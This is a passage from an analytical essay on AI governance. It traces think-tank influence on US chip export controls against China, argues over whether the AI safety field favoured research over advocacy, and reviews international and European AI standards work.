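The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the fullest account of the next steps, draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Khan and Tarun Chhabra, another CSET researcher, had joined Matheny and Buchanan in the White House. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls. The incoming team had already been told during the presidential transition to start work on chipmaking equipment, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the plan. Biden approved the controls in early 2022.

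The Commerce Department published them on 7 October as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

| Subject | CSET's advice, 2020–2021 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Presume denial for advanced Chinese fabs | Presumes denial for Chinese-owned fabs making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below |
| Know-how | Restrict technical data, partly to stop foreign firms repairing China's machines | Restricts US persons from supporting certain Chinese fabs |
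| Allies | Act together with the other producing countries | United States acts first and alone |
| AI chips | Allow civilian sales; refuse military and abusive users | Presumes denial for the most powerful chips, whoever the buyer is |
| Foreign-made chips | Use US jurisdiction over them sparingly | Applies it to advanced chips bound for China |
| AI chip purchases and cloud computing | Require reports on chip buyers; vet large cloud customers | No such scheme |

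The equipment controls closely follow the advice, but the ban on AI chips contradicts it. Khan had warned that broad chip controls "could severely and irreparably harm" the American industry, yet he helped design a policy that included them. CSET's influence therefore went beyond its written proposals, as Dafoe's field-building model would predict.

It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without CSET. The first Trump administration had put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a trade blacklist in 2019. That did little, because suppliers said goods made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration responded by expanding an obscure existing provision, the foreign direct product rule, to cover Huawei. The rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American equipment or know-how. The administration also blacklisted SMIC, China's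 leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch to hold back ASML's best machines. The foreign direct product rule, which was the most powerful legal tool in the October rule, was therefore older than CSET.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, also recommended chip controls in its 2021 report. Chris McGuire, who led its research and then joined the administration, told The Wire China that his colleagues had seen a chokepoint in the supply chain and that Trump's officials had shown how to use it. Matheny was a member of the commission, so it was not a fully independent source of the idea.

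Events in 2022 affected the timing of the controls. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was about to begin full production of its H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official said the exercises made the need to act quickly clearer, although work on the controls was already well under way.

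Some tightening of the controls was therefore very likely even without CSET. CSET most plausibly contributed to their design, since it had worked out which machines mattered and which countries made them. It had also trained people who could turn that knowledge into a regulation.

### Tightening, then bargaining

In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan somewhat reluctantly agreed to follow the United States. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said Japan could accept losing Chinese sales but not a conflict with the United States. Both countries' rules remained looser than the American ones.

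Nvidia meanwhile designed slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, quotes the Commerce Department's view that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The administration banned them in October 2023. Commerce had wanted to let Nvidia sell something close to an A800, but the White House and the other departments refused. Matheny, by then at RAND, told colleagues that month that its analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

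In December 2024 Commerce extended the export controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and to more equipment made abroad. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have governed sales of AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before companies had to comply.

Trump's policy towards China itself changed direction several times:

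- April 2025: The administration stops sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China.
- July–August 2025: It reverses the ban, and Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.
- September 2025: Beijing appears to forbid Chinese companies to buy certain Nvidia chips, as CSET (2025) reported.
- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, a stronger version of the H100 that Biden's officials had hurried to keep out of China.
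- January 2026: Commerce replaces the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review.

The controls were regulations, so a new administration could loosen them without Congress. Loosening them was also easier because many of the specialists had left, which one former official compared to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists". The White House closed the National Security Council directorate that had done much of the work, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30 per cent of its export policy and licensing staff.

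Khan considered the risk of Chinese retaliation in his 2021 brief but concluded that drastic action was unlikely, because it would drive supply chains out of China. China later restricted a growing list of critical minerals. In May 2025 Washington imposed controls on chip-design software in response to limits on rare earths, then lifted them in July when Beijing agreed to resume some sales. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (June 2026), Bresnick wrote that the rare-earth restrictions had "spooked" Washington into a technological détente. The forecasting error helped undo the policy because China had a chokepoint of its own.

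### Smuggling, Chinese chips and Chinese models

Smugglers have moved a large but unknown number of chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because the evidence is thin. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes how Singapore charged three men over servers that ended up in Malaysia, and notes that such cases came to light by chance. CNAS (2025) considered American efforts against smuggling under-resourced.

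Chinese production has grown but was still small in 2025. The Wire China reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far below its own demand. In August, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that Biden's rules had wrongly assumed China could not make enough chips to export. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (December 2024) put the best Chinese-made chips about five years behind the leaders.

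The equipment controls have slowed China but not stopped it. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip that SMIC had made without EUV machines. CSET analyzed 2025 data and found that Chinese toolmakers were steadily gaining market share, particularly in ion implanters, deposition, and etch and clean tools. Khan had expected China to advance fastest outside lithography, so he preferred controls that included lithography.

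The gap between the two countries' AI models is narrower than the gap between their chips. In July 2025, CNAS (2025) expected the model gap to widen as the controls took hold. At the end of 2025 the strongest models were still American, but the best Chinese ones were only months behind. This is a weak test of the policy, because the gap might have been even smaller without any controls. Also, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 revision.

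### Whether the controls reduced risk

Supporters argue that the controls prolong the American lead. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says the aim is to hold the advantage for as long as China cannot make the technology itself. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy under both Trump and Biden, says selling the H20 helped China get by while it worked toward self-sufficiency. CNAS (2026) also offers a good reply to the claim that sales do the United States no harm. It argues that factories cannot expand fast enough to meet demand, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied users.

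Critics doubt that the controls can do what their advocates promise. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with CoCom, the Cold War system through which Western governments restricted exports to the communist bloc, and disputes official assurances that the controls would stay narrowly targeted. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) argues that they speed up China's efforts to build its own industry and deprive American companies of money for research; Nvidia alone reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 ban. But China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, as the subsidies in Khan's 2021 brief show, so the controls can explain only part of that effort.

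Another objection is that the policy made an arms race more likely. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses think tanks linked to effective altruism of promoting a hawkish agenda. The accusation has some merit. Open Philanthropy founded CSET hoping to correct officials who cared too much about technological superiority, yet in September 2022 Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan were by then helping to carry out that policy.

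A lead reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the leading country uses the time to be careful, and the October rule did nothing to make American developers do so. When the rule came out, the forum post *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* left open how it would affect catastrophic risks. The controls clearly worsened the trade conflict, but they did not end all cooperation on AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

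## Whether the field did too much research and too little advocacy

The chip controls show that even after a government adopts a policy, it can be unclear whether the policy makes a catastrophe less likely. This problem had troubled funders from the start. Muehlhauser called it "sign uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, and gave it as his main reason for studying many policies before campaigning for them.

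### The reason for waiting

Muehlhauser's 2020 post for Open Philanthropy gave two examples of changes that could do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or might increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth and calmer politics, but it would leave less time to develop safeguards.

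He calculated in a footnote how much this uncertainty could reduce a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing an equally large harm, its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000. The value halves even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. If harm were as likely as benefit, the expected value would be zero.

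A foundation that backs long shots can accept many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire. Open Philanthropy also wanted a minimum average benefit per dollar, and uncertainty about whether pursuing a goal would help or harm often put the goal's expected benefit below that minimum. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in governance than in technical safety research.

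The same numbers give a rough value for research. A study that identified every harmful grant in advance would let the foundation decline them and get back to 40 units, so it would be worth up to 20 units. But the opportunity has to still exist when the study is finished. If the chance of that is below one half, acting immediately is better, because waiting would yield fewer than 20 units on average.

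Open Philanthropy mostly funded research, training and advice to governments. It supported advocacy for the few goals it had come to favour, such as better methods for gaining confidence that advanced systems are safe, but in 2020 it had no concrete list of them. It also made four grants to the Future of Life Institute between 2015 and 2018, though it estimated that less than 35% of each went to governance.

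In late 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, to find out which of 53 goals experts favoured. The think tank also asked respondents for their overall plan for surviving advanced AI, their estimate of the risk and their forecast of when such AI would arrive. It shares the results only with readers who request access, so the public page does not show how far the experts agreed on any goal. One of the people behind the survey later regretted its timing, because ChatGPT and the events after it had created opportunities for policy that the questions did not cover.

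### The open letters of 2023

The best-known piece of advocacy, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, came from outside the think tanks. It asked AI labs to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it at first, and it had more than 30,000 signatures by September. No pause followed, but Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI.

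The organisers claimed more for the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk and lists what followed: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. All of these could have resulted from ChatGPT, or from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before the letter.

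The evidence is better in Brussels. On 17 April (the date is from Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*), twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) from several political groups, including both lead negotiators on the AI Act, published a reply of sorts. They wrote that they shared some of the institute's concerns, disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and accepted its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for foundation models within the Act and asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to convene a global summit. But they also wrote that the arrival of powerful AI in public use had made them reconsider their work, so the institute's letter was at most one of their reasons.

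The second appeal, published in May by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, was a single 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It had more than 350 signatures, according to The European Conservative's *Digital Leaders Urge Action Against “Risk of Extinction From AI”*. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google. The statement contained no policy proposal, which probably made it easier for company leaders to sign.

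Politicians soon began citing it. Rishi Sunak shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* in September, von der Leyen (2023) read the whole sentence to the European Parliament and proposed an international scientific panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. In October, Sunak made the same comparison with pandemics and war in his speech announcing Britain's AI safety institute, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics*.

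It is hard to credit the statement with the British decisions, because Sunak's government had already announced its taskforce in April. He also met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, days before the statement appeared, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed "existential threats". The statement did not change his position on regulation at first. The day after it appeared, Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch". The two appeals clearly changed what heads of government were willing to say in public, but there is much less evidence that they changed a particular decision, except perhaps the MEPs' commitment on foundation models.

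### A window without finished proposals

Some people in the field thought they had been badly unprepared for 2023. In the online discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a long-time reader asked why nobody had spent the previous decade training spokespeople, writing material for the public and building contacts in politics.

Several replies disputed the premise. One person wrote that the community had been tiny until the year before, that people such as Jason Matheny could hardly have used their time better, and that any media plan would have become outdated every couple of years. Another pointed to favourable press coverage and British government funding as signs that the earlier work had succeeded. Someone from the Center for AI Safety had seen the surge of interest coming in 2022 and had moved from technical work to writing for wider audiences.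 But a researcher at an AI company conceded that, with more warning of how suddenly opinion would change, the community should have had more "huge asks" ready.

Muehlhauser's own list of asks supports this last reply. In the spring of 2023 Muehlhauser, in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, wrote that much had changed since 2020 and named twelve policies that he now thought would improve the odds:

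- on computing: track advanced chips and license large clusters, require security features on chips, and create ways to shut clusters down quickly
- on frontier models: license their development, control their export, set security standards, require tests that include an independent audit, and make developers report certain incidents
- on research: pay for some kinds of safety work and for defensive computer security
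- on company law: clarify liability for harm, and let developers cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust rules

He was less uncertain than before, but he still warned that any of the policies might do more harm than good. As far as he knew, nobody had worked one out in enough detail to put it into effect immediately. By then ChatGPT had been available for months. Alstott was circulating his licensing plan that same spring, so experts were still drafting proposals when politicians were already looking for them.

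Some of that drafting could have started earlier. Khan had already suggested in a 2021 brief that sellers report who was buying AI chips, but spent only a page on the idea. Not knowing whether a chip registry would help or do harm is a good reason not to campaign for one, but a weaker reason not to draft the law, since the draft can be held back until somebody has checked.

GovAI's *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* shows more agreement, though on a different question. GovAI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether leading AI developers should adopt each of 50 practices. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with every one. Experts could apparently agree on what developers should do while still disagreeing about which laws would get them to do it.

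### Counting researchers and advocates

In 2025, the head of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

He took the data from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in communications or government relations as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He included people at American institutions who seemed to favour some active form of AI governance, but left out government employees, professors without a link to a policy institute, technical safety researchers, and groups that mainly recruit or raise money. He also left out his own ten staff, because most of the field's institutional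 donors had refused to fund them and he expected them to need new jobs soon.

He argued against this ratio by treating research as support work, which is useful only insofar as it makes the core workers more productive. A one-person taco stand does not need a full-time accountant, however good. A surveyor who makes builders 10% more productive adds the equivalent of 100 workers to a crew of 1,000, but only a fifth of a worker to a crew of two. He considered advocacy the core work because he thought the problem was AI companies' bad incentives, which further study would not change. He also allowed for advocacy by researchers. If they all spent a tenth of their time on it and were half as effective as professionals, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

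The figures are rough because, by his own account, he made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance. He offered the underlying list only privately, case by case. If his ten staff all counted as advocates, the ratio would fall to about 3.1. He also had an obvious interest in the conclusion because he headed an advocacy group that had lost its funding.

The treatment of government employees is a bigger problem. Under these rules, Matheny, Buchanan and Khan would count as researchers during their CSET years and disappear from the figures once they joined the White House, when they had the most influence. In the chip case, the researchers ended up making the policy themselves. The count therefore shows that few people outside government were employed to persuade politicians, but not that research had no other way of reaching them.

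### The case for more advocacy in 2026

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, made a similar case in July 2026 and cited the same ratio. He wanted at least one advocate per researcher, and perhaps three. He argued that the field had enough good ideas but lacked politicians who understood the problem. Companies had not even adopted the safety measures experts already recommended.

His best-known figure is that 40 current members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. He gave a doubling time of about 5.5 months, but that rate can describe only part of the period. Growth from five members to 40 is three doublings in more than three years, or roughly one a year. He estimated that only about three of the 40 had backed serious action.

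He also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. About 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% mentioned human extinction or permanent loss of power. He blamed this partly on self-censorship. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, had drafted a joint submission that named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it.

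He argued that events won't persuade politicians without help from advocates, because an alarming event changes policy only if officials already know what it means. After Anthropic's Mythos announcement, most of the officials he met only worried about cyberattacks or suspected hype. But he also said that Mythos and the White House meeting that followed may have done more to raise political awareness of cyber risks than all the civil society groups combined. This is a large concession, since he argues that advocates are the scarce resource.

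His most direct example of success comes from Canada, where one employee of ControlAI, a campaign group, approached members of parliament, assembled a cross-party group that signed a public statement, and set off a series of hearings on superintelligence. Hearings fall far short of legislation, but they are much closer to a traceable effect of advocacy than a rise in the number of speeches.

Opinion among the field's leaders has moved in the same direction. The organisers of a 2026 summit on existential risks asked attendees which areas most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy was among the top choices, while technical safety research came tenth of fourteen. The organisers had chosen whom to invite, and one attendee complained that the poll mostly amplified views already common in that circle.

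### The case that advocates pushed too early

In December 2024, Leicht had drawn almost the opposite lesson from the same period. He thought the opening after ChatGPT was too small for the ambitions of the people who tried to use it. In his judgement, two years of meetings and reports had not made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. Meanwhile, the critics of California's failed bill, SB 1047, had got to know each other and learned which arguments worked.

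He also doubted that advocates could take much credit for public concern, because he expected that smaller accidents would alarm people anyway on most paths to very dangerous AI. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a similar strategy, in which governments avoid regulating too much in the short term while building the capacity to respond later.

Events since then support part of Leicht's argument. The Mythos announcement and the Hugging Face break-in influenced Washington more in 2026 than earlier warnings had. His forecast about the opposition was less accurate in California, where the governor signed a narrower safety law, SB 53, less than ten months after Leicht wrote.

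Leicht and the two think-tank heads disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The head of the Center for AI Policy also criticised the campaigning of 2022 to 2024, because advocates had backed an executive order that only one party supported. He wanted bills ready for a crisis, with sponsors from both parties. Leicht accepted that anyone who believed 2023 was the only chance should have pushed harder.

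An Open Philanthropy employee offered a different defence when replying to a complaint that the foundation had neglected public campaigning in Europe. The employee said the foundation had needed time to hire people who could judge such projects, and doubted that money should have moved away from the policy research that had identified solutions for the EU's AI Act or from the work on the ground in Brussels. But the employee also thought the pause letter had made the quieter conversations with officials more productive, because the officials already knew the subject. If so, the ratio of researchers to advocates is the wrong thing to argue about, because each group's work depends on the other's.

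Muehlhauser gave the general version of this defence in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum post written while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft. He wrote that most concrete progress came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument was a small part of it, perhaps necessary but far from sufficient. His examples included the network of AI safety institutes and the chip export controls. Both support his point about how policies get adopted, but they also show its limits, because quiet work leaves few voters or politicians who would object to losing them. The Trump administration could weaken the American institute and the chip controls without a vote in Congress.

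Founders Pledge has begun to fund that kind of protection. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the country's AI safety policy. It reasoned that rebuilding the institutions would cost far more than defending them.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Much of the dispute depends on whether there will be more opportunities to act, as Leicht's advice assumes. Muehlhauser's calculation includes this as the chance that an opportunity will remain after the research is done. The 2026 incidents were the sort of warnings Leicht expected, but they came only three years after the first opportunity, and British testers were already struggling to keep up with the models. Anyone who expects AI to outperform human researchers within a year or two has little reason to save political capital for later.

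The effect of advocacy would be easier to measure. Campaigners could brief a randomly chosen half of a parliament's members first and the rest six months later, then compare what the two groups signed, proposed and voted for during those six months. Because news reaches both groups at the same time, this would separate the campaigners' influence from that of the news, which the counts of speeches and signatures cannot do.

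No such experiment could remove sign uncertainty, because a campaign may succeed in passing a harmful law. The main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of AI safety work, has said that the question still comes up regularly in the fund's grant discussions. It is easier to answer for some of Muehlhauser's twelve policies than for others. Incident reports mainly give a regulator information, and a government can stop collecting them if they prove useless. If a licensing system favoured the largest companies, as the researcher Deborah Raji feared, those companies would have a reason to defend it.

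## Shaping international technical standards

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, a research affiliate of GovAI, urged people worried about advanced AI to join the expert committees that write technical standards while the first AI standards were still in draft. Unlike laws, standards seemed possible to shape without persuading a parliament or a president. Few politicians follow the committees' work, and companies adopt many standards without any legal duty.

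A standard is an agreed text that describes how to make, test or manage something. Some standards cover products, setting details such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the signals a laptop sends to join a Wi-Fi network. Others cover how an organisation works, such as ISO 27001, which deals with data security. In 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 ISO 27001 certificates.

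### Who writes standards and why companies follow them

The main international bodies are ISO and the IEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies and committees with one vote each. They run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. An expert usually joins through a national committee, which comments on drafts and nominates people to the working groups that write them. The IEEE, an engineers' association known for its Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, lets individuals join most of its AI working groups directly. CEN and CENELEC write European standards. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes its own guidance and takes part in the international committees.

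None of these bodies can force a company to do anything. Cihon listed the pressures that make companies follow their texts anyway:

- Law: A regulator can make a standard compulsory by citing it in a rule.
- Procurement: A US defence official can write a standard into a contract and then use it to check the contractor's work.
- Trade rules: A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement tells members to use international standards in their product rules where suitable ones exist. It has exceptions for urgent safety and security problems, and governments have successfully resolved few disputes under it.
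- Customers: Multinationals demand that their suppliers follow standards. A company that must comply in one large market may also comply elsewhere, then lobby for the same rule abroad so that local rivals bear the same cost. DuPont did this after the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- Insurance and liability: Following a standard can lower a company's premiums and protect it in court.

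American states have begun to use AI standards in this way. Under a 2025 Texas law, following NIST's guidance on generative AI can help a company defend itself against penalties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but doesn't name any specific standards.

The EU gives standards more legal weight than this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished European standard and, if it matches the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following this harmonised standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method meets those requirements.

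### Cihon's argument

Cihon feared that governments competing for AI companies would keep their rules weak. He thought that standards could reduce this danger in four steps:

1. Researchers who care about safety join the committees, or a multinational body such as the Partnership on AI sends people as a liaison.
2. They get safety practices into the text. Committees expect technical arguments, so a single expert can have more influence there than by testifying to a parliament.
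3. Labs adopt the standard. Each lab then knows something about how its rivals work, without anyone publishing dangerous details, and has less reason to fear that being careful will put it behind.
4. Laws, buyers and trade rules spread the standard to labs that would not have chosen it.

He also sketched two standards he wanted the committees to write eventually. The first was a safety checklist on which researchers would record, before starting a project, exactly what the system should do, what they had done to make it robust and how they would check it. Later versions could sort projects by risk, and outside certifiers might monitor a lab's use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time. The second was a common measure of what AI systems can do, which governments could use in a future agreement. ISO's methods for measuring greenhouse gas emissions play a similar part in climate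 policy.

Researchers could develop a standard outside a committee and seek ISO's adoption later, an approach Cihon called "parallel standards development". Bell Laboratories created the C programming language and Adobe created the PDF format before ISO adopted them. An approved outside organisation could also submit a finished specification for national bodies to vote on, and more than a hundred standards had been made this way. The approach suited safety research, where the first attempts at good practice were likely to come from a few labs and universities.

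Cihon acknowledged that the main weakness of his argument concerns incentives. Everyone gains from using the same Wi-Fi protocol, so nobody has to enforce it. But a factory owner who cuts emissions pays the whole cost while the neighbours get much of the benefit, so each owner would like the others to go first. Economists model this as a prisoner's dilemma, and a standard for such a problem needs somebody to reward companies that comply or punish those that don't.

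International standards can work to some extent. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per site. Companies paid partly to improve their reputation with regulators. But as Cihon noted, ISO 14001 did not solve the larger environmental problems.

Standards are harder to spread to basic AI research, because the lab is not selling anything yet. No customer can demand a safety standard in a contract, and the WTO agreement covers only products and their related processes. Cihon found no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research, and he thought a safety standard for it was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers. The pressures that spread standards are therefore weakest when a lab is training a new model, the stage that worried people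 in the field most.

### Did the labs and safety researchers join?

When Cihon wrote, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. The IEEE groups had very few volunteers from leading labs. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since, so it is hard to tell how much attendance has improved. A few safety groups have joined standards work, including the French nonprofit SaferAI, which took part in the European work.

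The government institutes that test frontier models had the most relevant knowledge, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes their engagement with standards as "fairly limited so far", even though the American institute was officially tasked with helping to develop them. The paper also explains why SC 42 was not well suited to urgent safety work. The committee cannot set its own agenda and instead responds to members' proposals, and each proposal must show a market need. Drafting is slow, ISO and the IEC typically revise a standard only every five years, and most finished standards are behind a paywall.

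The committees finished some of the work that Cihon had recommended. In 2019 he thought safety researchers would be most useful on SC 42's project on the robustness of neural networks, and by 2024 the committee had published guidance on that subject. He also recommended an IEEE project on systems that fail safely, which the IEEE authorised in July 2017 and published seven years later as IEEE 7009-2024. By then, government testers were studying dangers such as the use of large language models to break into company networks, which nobody had yet done in 2019.

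The 2024 paper proposed three groupings of countries through which the institutes could do better, and rated each one:

| Grouping | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
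| Worldwide, with SC 42's membership | Low | High | Low | Shared interpretability methods |

SC 42, which Cihon had considered the most promising place to work on standards, was weak on both speed and expertise. The Seoul group looked better suited to frontier safety, but it depended on its member governments having similar goals, which became less likely after the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025.

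### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

The two best-known AI standards appeared in 2023. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January, and ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its work on AI. Managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess its risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, decide how to respond, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it omits. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

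NIST's framework is voluntary and offers no certification. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out where a system will be used and what could go wrong), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide which risks to deal with and how). A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

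In principle, both texts apply to companies that train frontier models, and Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. But the company decides which activities the certificate covers and how much risk is acceptable. The standard names no dangerous capabilities to test for and no results that should stop training, so even a reckless lab could meet it if it documented its decisions and followed its own procedures. The NIST supplement is more specific about the dangers, but the actions it recommends are optional.

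General texts like these leave room for others to add detail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes the two as foundations that newer standards turn into working requirements. Its examples are STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, and AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The paper declares a conflict of interest, so its comparison is not neutral. Cihon had expected lower insurance premiums to encourage companies to follow standards, and by 2026 a company in the insurance business was writing one. It did so because customers want to know whether the AI agents they buy are reliable, so this pressure also comes from the market for finished products.

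### The late European standards

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The standards were due by August 2025, a year before companies had to meet the requirements. In April 2025 the two bodies said the standards would not be ready until 2026, Euronews (2025) reported.

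That October, the bodies took emergency measures to finish by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already on the committee would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If a public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

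The first standard, EN 18286, sets out how a provider of high-risk AI should manage quality. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. The citation, which gives the standard its legal effect, came ten weeks after the high-risk requirements were originally due to apply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a wider set of standards on subjects including risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

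In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes the European committee as the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community had seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. They argued about working methods, who could take part and how to run the committee. Elsewhere, Smith also blames a tight timetable, limited resources and the AI Act itself. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work, so the committee had to invent some of the content.

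Wide participation was supposed to strengthen the process, but it also slowed agreement, and outsiders still found the committee hard to follow. One group, which had been asking the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and mix of experts since December 2024, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

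The delay in standards helped postpone the law. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which moved the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late standards as one reason, along with late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. A government that wanted to relax the rules could also use the delay in standards as an argument.

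Cihon had expected laws to make standards more powerful. In the EU, companies and officials came to depend on standards to make the law workable, so delays in the standards weakened the law. The delays probably had little direct effect on catastrophic risk, because the postponed rules mainly cover the use of AI in sensitive settings. The European Commission had requested standards for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which concern high-risk systems rather than the training of general-purpose models.

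### Where frontier safety practice was written down

Developers' own safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice contain much more about frontier models than the standards do. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, and the duties it supports began to apply on schedule in August 2025. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, whom Cihon had thanked for help with the 2019 paper, was a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups. So people from the field helped write detailed rules for AI developers, but they did so outside the standards bodies.

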